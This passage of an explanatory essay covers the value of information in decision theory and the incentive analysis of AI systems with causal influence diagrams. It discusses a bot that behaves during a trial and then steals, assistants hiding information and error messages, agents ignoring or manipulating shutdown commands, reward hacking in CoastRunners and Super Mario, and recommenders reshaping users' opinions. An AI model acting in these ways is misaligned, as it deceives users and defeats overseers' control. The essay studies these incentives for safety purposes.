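If Anna sees the forecast in secret, she can agree to share only when her own harvest will fail. If Ben knows that she has seen it, he will take her willingness to share as a sign that his harvest will succeed, and refuse.

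Ignoring the forecast and offering to share either way would not help Anna. An ideal agent can freely ignore a fact, but Ben has no reason to believe that she would share a harvest she knows to be good. She loses because Ben knows she is informed. If, before seeing the forecast, she could make a binding promise to share, Ben would accept it and both would get 7.07 again.

Adding one information link to a graph is therefore correct only when the forecast is secret. In an influence diagram of Anna's decision, Ben's response is a chance node, and the value of information is defined with every chance node's distribution held fixed. The link from Harvest to Anna's decision is then worth 8.54 − 7.07 = 1.46 (calculated before rounding). If Ben reacts to her being informed, his distribution changes too, and the comparison is between two different models. To represent this, the analyst can make Ben's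 response a second decision with its own utility node, then find the equilibrium with and without the link. An equilibrium is a set of policies from which nobody gains by deviating alone. The link is now worth 5 − 7.07 = −2.07 to Anna.

Economists call the harm from a public forecast the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) compared private and public foreknowledge in a market where everyone starts with the same goods and beliefs. Each person has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if the weather is good (60% probability) or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims to next year's corn that pay out only in good weather or only in bad weather.

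Someone who secretly learns that the weather will be good can sell their claims to corn that would be delivered only in bad weather. Selling at the current price leaves them with 333 units of corn next year instead of 200. If everyone learns it, the price of those claims drops to zero, nobody trades, and everyone has the same corn as before. Advance knowledge of the weather that everyone shares is therefore worthless in this market, yet each person has a strong reason to spend resources on getting it privately.

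Public foreknowledge becomes valuable if people can use it to produce more. Suppose each person can give up one unit of corn now to grow 2.5 extra units next year, but must choose in advance which weather to plant for. At the original prices, everyone plants for bad weather. A public forecast of good weather makes them all switch. Someone who gets that forecast secretly would still plant for bad weather, because 2.5 units of bad-weather corn still sell for enough to buy 4.2 units of good-weather corn.

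Better memory can do harm in the same way a forecast can. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot, Bobble, that offers a customer, Alice, a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a small compensation. If it behaves, it gets access to her money and can either invest it for both of them or steal it. A Bobble that can't remember whether the trial is over has to use the same rule during and after it. Cheating would probably get it caught in the trial, so it behaves, and Alice can trust it. A Bobble with perfect memory would behave in the trial and steal the money afterwards. Alice foresees this and turns down the offer, leaving both worse off. With some payoffs, perfect memory can eliminate almost everything either player would have gained.

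### An assistant that hides information

Anna and Ben's interests conflict once one of them knows who will be lucky. More information should be safer when players have the same payoff. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Bassan and colleagues that extra information improves the equilibria of such games for everyone if all players move once and at the same time. Emmons and colleagues ask what happens when one player can also affect what the other sees.

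In these games, a human and an AI assistant share a payoff function that only the human knows, and each may see only part of the world. An action by the assistant interferes with the human's observation if another action would have the same effects and immediate payoff but let her see strictly more. "More" has Blackwell's meaning, so what she sees under the first action is a garbled copy of what she would see under the second.

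Suppose the human wants to install one of ten versions of a program. Her computer lists the available versions, but only some are compatible with her other software. The assistant knows which ones, and it can only remove versions from the list. She earns 1 for installing a compatible version and 0 otherwise. The assistant should remove the incompatible versions, so that any version she picks from the list will work. Emmons and colleagues use this example to show that sometimes every optimal pair of policies includes interference.

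This is consistent with the theorem about free information, because showing the full list instead of the filtered one replaces an observation rather than adding a link. The filtered list contains information that the full list lacks, since the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions. Removing versions at random would only garble the list. In the graph, compatibility affects the filtered list through the assistant's decision but doesn't affect the full list. A human who saw both lists would do at least as well as with either one alone.

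Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for the assistant's whole policy, based on what a human who knows that policy can infer. Filtering out incompatible versions is not interference in this sense. They prove that an optimal pair of policies without such interference always exists. The assistant can replace a garbling policy with a more informative one, because the human can do the garbling herself.

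The assistant also has no need to hide individual facts if it knows nothing that the human doesn't, or if it can send her unlimited messages without penalty. In one example, the assistant installs software with error logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, she should do nothing. With one, she can run the experiment only after a successful installation, for an average of 0.5, so the best assistant turns logging on. Emmons and colleagues cite earlier work that found that training an AI system on human ratings can reward it for hiding error messages.

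Real messages take time to read, and people can misunderstand them. People also don't always respond in the best way to an assistant's policy, which creates two more reasons to interfere. One is to learn what the human wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers, and the assistant will have to choose a computer for her later. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors or for ordinary ones, and a little about which company made the ordinary ones. If both of today's computers have ordinary processors, the assistant can't learn her main preference from her choice. It can find out by making one of them look like a graphics machine. She could instead use today's choice as a code for her main preference, but the two would have to agree on an odd convention in advance. Neither the code nor the false description is necessary if they can send each other messages.

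The other reason is human error. One common model, Boltzmann rationality, gives each option a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is its expected utility, so people make more mistakes when options are close. Suppose one of two commands is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual shows which command is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so its expected utility is 4. With $\beta=1$, the human's average payoffs are

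$$\text{manual: }\;\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{7}{1+e^{-7}}=3.86,\qquad \text{summary: }\;\frac{4}{1+e^{-4}}=3.93.$$

The summary is better because she picks the wrong command 27% of the time when she knows little is at stake. A perfectly rational human would get 4 from either. The result depends on the model of error, and someone who makes fewer mistakes on easy material might have a different reason to prefer the summary.

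Hiding information can send a signal, but it usually destroys some information too. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among products whose value is the sum of two parts, one visible only to the human and the other only to the assistant. When the assistant hides a product, it signals that the part it sees is low, but it also prevents the human from seeing her part. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

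### A future self with different aims

A person's interests can also conflict with those of their later self. Suppose a worker can stay out late before an early shift. Staying out is worth 10 to her, and the next day's tiredness is worth −16 if the shift is light or −40 if it is heavy, with equal probability. On the morning before the evening out, she counts both in full and wants to go home early whatever the shift. By the evening, she counts the tiredness at only half.

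If she hasn't seen the roster, her evening self compares a pleasure of 10 with 14, which is half the average harm of staying out, and goes home. If she has seen that the shift is light, she compares 10 with 8 and stays out. Her morning self considers this a loss of 6. Shifts are light half the time, so seeing the roster has a value of −3. She is better off not looking, a choice economists call strategic ignorance.

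Her underlying problem is self-control. If she could bind herself in the morning to go home early, the roster would do no harm. But she may have no way to bind herself, and then staying uninformed is the next best option. A graph with a single utility node can't represent this problem because her morning and evening selves have different payoffs. The analyst has to treat them as two players, as with Anna and Ben.

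### Evidence that misleads predictably

Even someone with stable aims can have reason to avoid evidence if they won't respond to it properly. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless. He is sure beforehand that they will still be dangerous, so he prevents himself from acting on what he hears.

The theorem doesn't need evidence to be certain, though. Someone who glimpses a cloth by candlelight may become 80% confident that it is green without learning any fact for sure. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, a 1989 paper with a later online date, extends the result to uncertain evidence of this kind. Skyrms shows that a more general condition is enough. For any statement $q$, the decision-maker's present probability must satisfy

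$$P(q\mid \text{my later probability of }q\text{ is }p)=p.$$

A person who meets this condition trusts their later self's opinions, however that self arrives at them. Ulysses doesn't meet it.

Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which the condition may fail even though nobody tampers with the person's mind. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered here from 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can judge the direction only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so a person who considers all three equally likely becomes 67% confident that the position is even, when it is odd. If the position is even, they become 67% confident that it is odd.

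A person is offered two bets at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the position is odd, the other if it is even. Each bet has a 50% chance of winning before the person looks, so the best choice is to buy neither. After looking, they will always buy the losing one. Since they can work this out in advance, they should prefer not to look.

Ahmed and Salow argue that an imprecise glance doesn't show exactly which range one has narrowed the position down to. If it did, a person who had narrowed it down to 52, 53 or 54 could infer that it must be 53. Some philosophers think people can always tell what their evidence is, which would make the example impossible. Ahmed and Salow don't try to settle this dispute. They conclude that the theorem is less obvious than it seems because it depends on a controversial claim about perception.

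A better objection is that people would consider the middle of the range most likely. If someone who glances at 53 gives it a probability of 80% and assigns 10% each to 52 and 54, they will buy the winning bet. Looking can do harm at some price only if each neighbouring position has a probability above 25%. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, lists several recent versions of the theorem with weaker premises. Ahmed and Salow note that two of these allow some imprecise evidence but still exclude cases like the clock.

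### Other rules for choosing

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that still holds in the clock example, which is that you should make your action depend on the true answer to a question whenever doing so is free. A machine that read the exact position and placed the right bet would earn 40 cents every time. Making your action depend on the answer can't be worse than choosing one action now, because you could choose the same action for every answer.

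Adding an information link gives the decision-maker more policies to choose from and removes none. However they rank policies, the link can't leave them worse off, provided that they follow the chosen policy after seeing the observation. An expected-utility maximiser with stable aims will follow it. Under some other decision rules, the policy that seems best in advance is no longer attractive once the observation arrives.

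Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility is one such rule. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the chance of doing at least that well. If the utilities from worst to best are $u_1,\dots,u_n$, and $p_i$ is the chance of getting at least $u_i$, the value of a gamble is

$$u_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r(p_i)\,(u_i-u_{i-1}).$$

With $r(p)=p$, this is ordinary expected utility. With $r(p)=p^2$, the decision-maker gives less weight to improvements that are unlikely.

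A lottery draws one of 100 tickets. The safe option pays \$1 million whatever the ticket. The risky one pays nothing for ticket 1, \$5 million for tickets 2 to 11, and \$1 million for the rest. Utility is the square root of the payoff in millions, and $r(p)=p^2$. The safe option is worth 1 and the risky one is worth $0.99^2\times1+0.1^2\times1.24=0.992$, so the decision-maker prefers the safe one.

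Now suppose they can learn for free whether the ticket is among the first 11. If it is, the risky option has a 10/11 chance of paying \$5 million and is worth 1.85, so they will take it. If it isn't, both options pay \$1 million. Looking therefore means choosing the risky option, which they consider worse before looking, so they should refuse to look. An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem, because tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options and so can't affect the choice.

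The example is a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer the safe option here, but prefer the risky one if tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences. Critics say a bookmaker could exploit such people by charging them a fee to withhold the information. Ahmed and Salow report two replies. One is that no such bookmakers exist. The other is that the fee isn't wasted, because without paying it the person would have looked and then taken the risky option. Some theorists think a rational person would stick to the original plan, in which case looking is harmless.

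Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that looking for more evidence before a decision can be irrational when the possible gains don't make up for the risk that the evidence is misleading. This argument concerns the practical value of evidence, and refusing evidence might still be a mistake for someone who only wants accurate beliefs. Pettigrew presents a 1997 theorem by Graham Oddie that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of one's beliefs. But Ahmed and Salow mention an argument that anyone who accepts avoiding risk as rational can't use this distinction between practical value and accuracy to explain what is wrong with avoiding evidence.

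Imprecise probabilities cause a similar problem. Suppose a bet on a fair coin costs 40 cents and pays a dollar for heads. A stranger has put a red or a blue card in a box, independently of the coin, and the bettor has no idea how likely each colour is. Someone offers to say whether the coin and the card match, meaning heads with red or tails with blue. If they match, the chance of heads becomes the chance that the card is red, and if they don't, it becomes the chance that the card is blue. Either chance could be anything from 0 to 1.

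Suppose the bettor judges each action by its worst expected payoff over all the probabilities they consider possible. Before hearing the answer, they expect to gain 10 cents from the bet. After either answer, the bet's worst expected payoff is a loss of 40 cents, so they won't buy it, and the free answer costs them 10 cents on average. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem fails under the plausible decision rules for imprecise probabilities. They stress that whether free evidence can be harmful depends on how one treats a sequence of decisions. In this example, a bettor who decided at the start to buy the bet whatever the answer, and did so, would lose nothing by listening.

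Evidential decision theory can also make free information unwelcome. Under this theory, people should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, even if the action doesn't cause the good outcome. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains \$1,000 and an opaque one contains either \$1 million or nothing. A person can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the person would take just that box. Evidential decision theorists take only the opaque box. Causal decision theorists take both, because the choice can't change what is already inside.

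Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the opaque box before choosing, and supposes that the predictor is just as reliable for people who get this offer. Once evidential decision theorists have seen the contents, they too will take both boxes, since their choice is no longer evidence about the million. They can foresee this, so they refuse to look. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, they expect \$990,000 if they don't look and only \$11,000 if they do. For causal decision theorists, looking makes no difference, and Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds for them in general, as long as the observation only gives them information about the state of the world.

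*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) considers a version in which the person sees the contents unless they pay \$1. An evidential decision theorist pays. Isaacs and Levinstein think this is less troubling than it looks, because paying prevents a later self from making a choice that the present self considers bad. The worker avoids the roster for a similar reason.

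Evidential decision theory can recommend avoiding bad news for its own sake. In one example, a prisoner's captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture him. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is green with 90% probability if he is safe and red with 90% probability if he isn't. Whenever he sees red, he can pay \$1 to make sure that any later light is red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he knows he will make the same choice every time he sees red. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does, the light he is looking at may be one that he rigged earlier, so it is weaker evidence and he assigns a lower probability to torture.

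Under evidential decision theory, he should therefore pay, although paying can't affect his fate or improve any later decision. Isaacs and Levinstein consider this clearly irrational. They acknowledge that the argument depends on a disputed question about what a person with memory loss should infer from seeing a red light now. On one view, he learns only that he sees red at least once, in which case paying doesn't make torture seem less likely.

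## Using the test to predict what an AI system will observe or ignore

Decision analysts usually draw an influence diagram to advise the person making a decision. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues instead drew the problem that developers train an AI system to solve, and used the graph to predict what the trained system would do. If the graph shows that one of the system's inputs is worthless, the developer knows that the system could do equally well without it, just as a doctor can skip a worthless observation.

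The prediction assumes the system is good at pursuing its objective, but it doesn't require anyone to understand how the system works inside. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that developers can therefore assess a whole training method instead of a single trained model. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds that the approach may suit AI systems better than people, because developers train AI systems on an explicit formula, whereas people only loosely maximise anything.

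In their 2019 preprint, Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an observation incentive for a variable if the variable has positive value of information. The one-decision test therefore also shows which observation incentives a graph allows.

### Predicting university grades

The main example in the 2021 paper is a university that uses a system to predict applicants' grades. It wants accurate predictions, but it doesn't want the system to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. The system observes each applicant's gender and high school. The graph has seven arrows:

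- Race → High school
- High school → Education
- Education → Grade
- Grade → Accuracy
- High school → Predicted grade
- Gender → Predicted grade
- Predicted grade → Accuracy

Predicted grade is the decision and Accuracy is the utility. The example assumes that race affects grades only through the school and that gender doesn't affect them at all.

High school is requisite because the path High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy is active. Gender is nonrequisite because its only arrow goes to Predicted grade, and every path from there to Accuracy is blocked. The decision blocks the path that continues directly to Accuracy, and High school, which the system already observes, blocks any path that turns back through it. An optimal predictor can therefore ignore gender.

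The system doesn't observe race. If we add a link from Race to Predicted grade, High school blocks every path from Race to Accuracy except the one through the decision, so race is nonrequisite too. But the system's predictions can still depend on race, because race affects which school an applicant attended.

For example, suppose applicants come equally from two racial groups, A and B. In group A, 80% went to a strong school and 20% to a weak one, and in group B the shares are reversed. At university, 80% of students from the strong school get good grades, but only 30% of those from the weak school do. The system predicts a good or a bad grade for each applicant and earns 1 if it is right.

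| System observes | Accuracy | Gain from also observing race | Share of group A predicted good grades | Share of group B predicted good grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school and gender | 75% | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Gender only | 55% | 10 points | 100% | 100% |

In group A, 70% of students get good grades, compared with 40% in group B. If a system observes a student's school, also knowing the student's race would not improve its predictions, yet those predictions exaggerate the difference between the groups.

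Carey, Langlois and colleagues introduced response incentives to describe this kind of dependence. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would change the decision in at least some cases. To check whether a graph allows one, the analyst deletes all nonrequisite information links and looks for a directed path from the variable to the decision. In the grade example, the path Race → High school → Predicted grade remains, but the link from Gender does not.

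Under a standard definition of fairness, a decision is counterfactually unfair if changing someone's race or gender would have changed it. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. To fix the grade predictor, they propose hiding the high school from it. With the numbers above, this removes the response to race but lowers accuracy by 20 points. It also makes information about race useful to the system, which it wasn't before. If another input, such as a postcode, revealed race, training would reward the system for using it.

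### The same data with different objectives

Observation incentives can distinguish systems that use identical data for different reasons. The 2019 preprint illustrates this with a dispute over admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted a larger share of male applicants than of female applicants because women tended to apply to more competitive departments.

Everitt and colleagues imagine two universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One wants to admit the right number of students to each department. The other secretly wants fewer women and marks down applicants to the departments that women prefer. In both cases, gender affects admission only through the choice of department.

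The first university has no observation incentive for gender, because once it knows the department, gender adds no information about its objective. The second may have one, since its objective depends directly on gender, which the department only partly indicates. Everitt and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why the second might be guilty of discrimination while the first is not. An outsider would have to know a university's real objective to apply this test, but the developers of an AI system know what they trained it to maximise.

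Carey and colleagues suggest that a system has an incentive to be unfair only if the sensitive attribute has both an observation incentive and a response incentive. The grade predictor that uses the high school would pass this combined test because race has no observation incentive there, yet it predicts good grades for 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Whether that result is acceptable depends on whether the school is a fair basis for the prediction, which can't be determined from the graph.

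### A command that the system can ignore

The worry about fairness is that a system will respond to something it should ignore. A system might also ignore something it should respond to, such as a command to stop. Suppose an AI agent is carrying out a task that has a 20% chance of being harmful. Only a human overseer can tell whether the task is harmful, and the overseer orders the agent to stop exactly when it is.

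Let the agent's payoff be 1 for finishing a harmless task, −3 for finishing a harmful one and 0 for stopping. Without the command, the agent should finish, for an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If it obeys the command, its expected payoff is 0.8. The command is therefore worth 0.6, and every optimal policy obeys it.

Either of two changes to the graph makes the command nonrequisite, so that an optimal agent can ignore the overseer. If the payoff counts only finished tasks, there is no arrow from Harm to the payoff, and the command carries no information the agent can use. If the agent can see for itself whether the task is harmful, that observation blocks the path from the command to the payoff.

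Even if the command is requisite, the agent might not obey it. An agent that wrongly believes tasks are never harmful will see no value in the command. Carey notes a similar weakness in proposals for AI systems that learn what a person wants by observing that person. If such a system starts with even slightly wrong assumptions, it might ignore or manipulate an instruction to shut down.

### Running the test on an AI system

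An analyst can apply the test as follows:

1. Choose a decision and write down the objective that training actually rewards.
2. Draw everything the system observes when making the decision, with information links.
3. Add the causes of those observations and of the objective, including anything the system should not use.
4. For each variable of interest, add an information link if there isn't one, and run the test.
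5. Delete the nonrequisite links and inspect those that survive. From each one, trace the arrows backwards to see what else could influence the decision.

The first step is easy to get wrong, because what developers reward can differ from what they want. Carey mentions an agent trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The agent learned to raise its score by repeatedly collecting power-ups instead of finishing the course. In a graph with "wins the race" as the utility, the positions of the power-ups would look far less important than they were to the agent.

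Software can do the fourth and fifth steps. Everitt and colleagues link to PyCID, an open-source Python library for causal influence diagrams. The test that van Merwijk and colleagues proved complete for graphs with several decisions also has an open-source implementation. A program can check whether a graph is soluble and which links remain, but it can't check whether the analyst drew the right graph.

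Many AI systems make a long series of decisions. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to reduce such a problem to one decision. The analyst can hold the rules for the other decisions fixed, though in reality those rules may change too. Or the analyst can treat the choice of the whole policy as a single decision, but this hides the step at which the system uses an observation.

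### Links that survive the test

A surviving link shows only that an incentive is possible. The input may still have no value, as with the doctor's weak test. Suppose 80% of students from one high school get good grades and 60% from the other, with half the applicants from each. The system should predict a good grade for everyone, so knowing an applicant's high school doesn't improve its predictions.

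The answer can change with how the developers score the system. Suppose the system instead reports the probability of a good grade, and its penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a good grade and 0 for a bad one. Without knowing the school, its best report is 70%, with an average penalty of 0.21. If it knows the school, it reports 80% or 60%, and the average penalty falls to 0.20, so every optimal policy now uses the school.

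The graph also can't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper. Everitt, Fox and colleagues call it a limitation that the analysis shows only whether a system has an incentive to respond, and they leave the question of when it will respond appropriately to future work. For instance, a developer who finds that a shutdown command is requisite still doesn't know whether the system will stop or do something else.

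### Inputs that a system uses without needing them

A nonrequisite observation can still influence even an optimal system. If exactly half the men and half the women from some school get good grades, predicting good grades for the men and bad grades for the women is as accurate as any other rule. The graph test guarantees only that at least one optimal policy ignores gender. This is why the definition of a response incentive refers to every optimal policy.

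Systems that learn from limited data can also mistake chance for a pattern. Suppose 60% of students from a school get good grades, regardless of gender, and the training data include ten women from that school. There is a 17% chance that fewer than half of them got good grades. In that case, a system that learned the most common outcome for each combination of school and gender would predict bad grades for all women from that school. It would be right about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% if it ignored gender.

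Removing gender as an input prevents this mistake. It doesn't lower the best attainable accuracy, because gender is nonrequisite. Removing other inputs can make learning harder. A fitness system that observes step counts doesn't need a walking distance calculated from them, but a simple system may be unable to calculate the distance itself. Everitt, Fox and colleagues list limits on computation and the choice of learning algorithm among the other factors that shape behaviour.

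If an application form gives both a school's name and its official code, the two inputs are like the doctor's identical sensors, and an optimal predictor can use either one. Neither has a response incentive on its own, so a developer who checked them separately might conclude that the system doesn't respond to the school. An extended version of the 2021 paper, included in Carey's thesis, addresses this by defining response incentives for sets of variables. The name and the code together have a response incentive because no optimal policy ignores both.

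How closely trained systems follow these predictions is an empirical question. Carey's thesis works through possible applications to AI but includes no experiments on AI systems.

### Missing arrows and proxies

A missing arrow can make a useful observation look worthless. Suppose gender affects which subjects students choose, and some subjects are graded more generously than others. Suppose also that one school sends equal numbers of men and women to university, where 80% of the women and 40% of the men get good grades. Using gender raises the predictor's accuracy for this school's applicants from 60% to 70%, so training on the data would reward the system for using it. An analyst who left the path from gender through subject choice to grades out of the graph would wrongly conclude that the predictor can ignore gender.

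Developers can also overlook what a system can do. The 2019 preprint mentions that someone made a Super Mario game run arbitrary code by choosing the right sequence of moves. An AI agent could in principle use the same trick to give itself a high reward without completing the game. A graph based on the rules of the game would have no arrow for this way of getting reward.

Everitt and colleagues reply that the causal relationships often follow directly from how developers design the agent and its objective. This is a good answer for the arrows from a system's official inputs and for the formula that determines its reward. It is weaker for arrows like the one from High school to Education, which describe the world outside the system. Everitt and colleagues also concede that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams.

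Even with a correct graph, the results can be misleading when one variable is a proxy for another. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive for one variable means little in practice if the system has an incentive for a close proxy, because both could lead to the same decisions. According to Everitt, Fox and colleagues, it is still an open question when a system will use one observation as a proxy for another.

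### Acting to get information

Information can be useful to a system that has no way to get it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. Knowing the altitude would still be valuable, so the pilot has an observation incentive for it, but the altitude can't affect what the pilot does. They therefore say that the 2019 definitions overstate the incentives that shape a policy. A response incentive avoids this problem because it requires a directed path from the variable to the decision.

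According to the 2019 preprint, an observation incentive for a hidden variable might mean several things in practice. The system may infer the variable from what it already sees, as the fitness system infers physical activity from step counts. If the graph only approximates reality, the system may also find a way to observe the variable directly, like a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards or a company that orders another market analysis.

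To predict whether a system will seek information, the analyst needs to include in the graph an action that obtains it. For the grade predictor that sees only gender, this could be a decision to look up the applicant's school in a database, with the same arrows as the doctor's decision to order a test. In the example with the strong and weak schools, knowing the school raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, so an optimal system makes the lookup only if it costs less than 0.20 per applicant.

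Sometimes the graph alone shows that a lookup isn't worth making. If the lookup could only return a nonrequisite observation and has no other benefit, any time or other resources spent on it are wasted. A system that has learned imperfectly might still make the lookup, just as it might use an input it doesn't need. It might also fail to learn a worthwhile action it never tried during training.

Systems can also try to improve the observations they already have. In the fitness example, upgrading the tracker's firmware would make the step count more accurate and lead to better advice about calories. The 2019 preprint calls the incentive to do this an intervention incentive for information, and distinguishes it from an incentive to change the user's activity directly. The system has no reason to improve the estimate of walking distance, because an optimal policy ignores it.

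### Changing the world instead of observing it

The 2020 and 2021 papers make a similar correction for control. An intervention incentive exists whenever a system would benefit from controlling a variable, even if it can't do so. For example, a chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned at once. An instrumental control incentive is narrower, and a graph allows one exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility.

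Suppose a system chooses posts for a social media user and is rewarded for clicks. The user's original opinions are worth knowing. The system can't change them, but its posts can change the user's later opinions, which affect the number of clicks. The system may therefore have an incentive to make the user more predictable, for instance by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. The system would still have a reason to learn what the user likes, but changing the user's opinions would no longer increase its reward.

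Carey's thesis adds impact incentives, which also cover side effects. A system may predictably change something while pursuing its objective even if the change doesn't increase its reward. Looking only at the paths that lead to a utility would miss these effects.

All these tests become less reliable when other systems adapt. In a common reinforcement learning design, one component, the actor, chooses actions to get high scores from another, the critic, whose objective is to predict the reward accurately. If we hold the critic's scores fixed, the actor gains nothing by changing the state of the world. But the critic learns which actions lead to states with high rewards and gives those actions higher scores, so the actor ends up behaving as if its objective were to control the state. Everitt, Fox and colleagues therefore restrict the one-decision test to cases where nothing else adapts to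 the change the analyst is considering.
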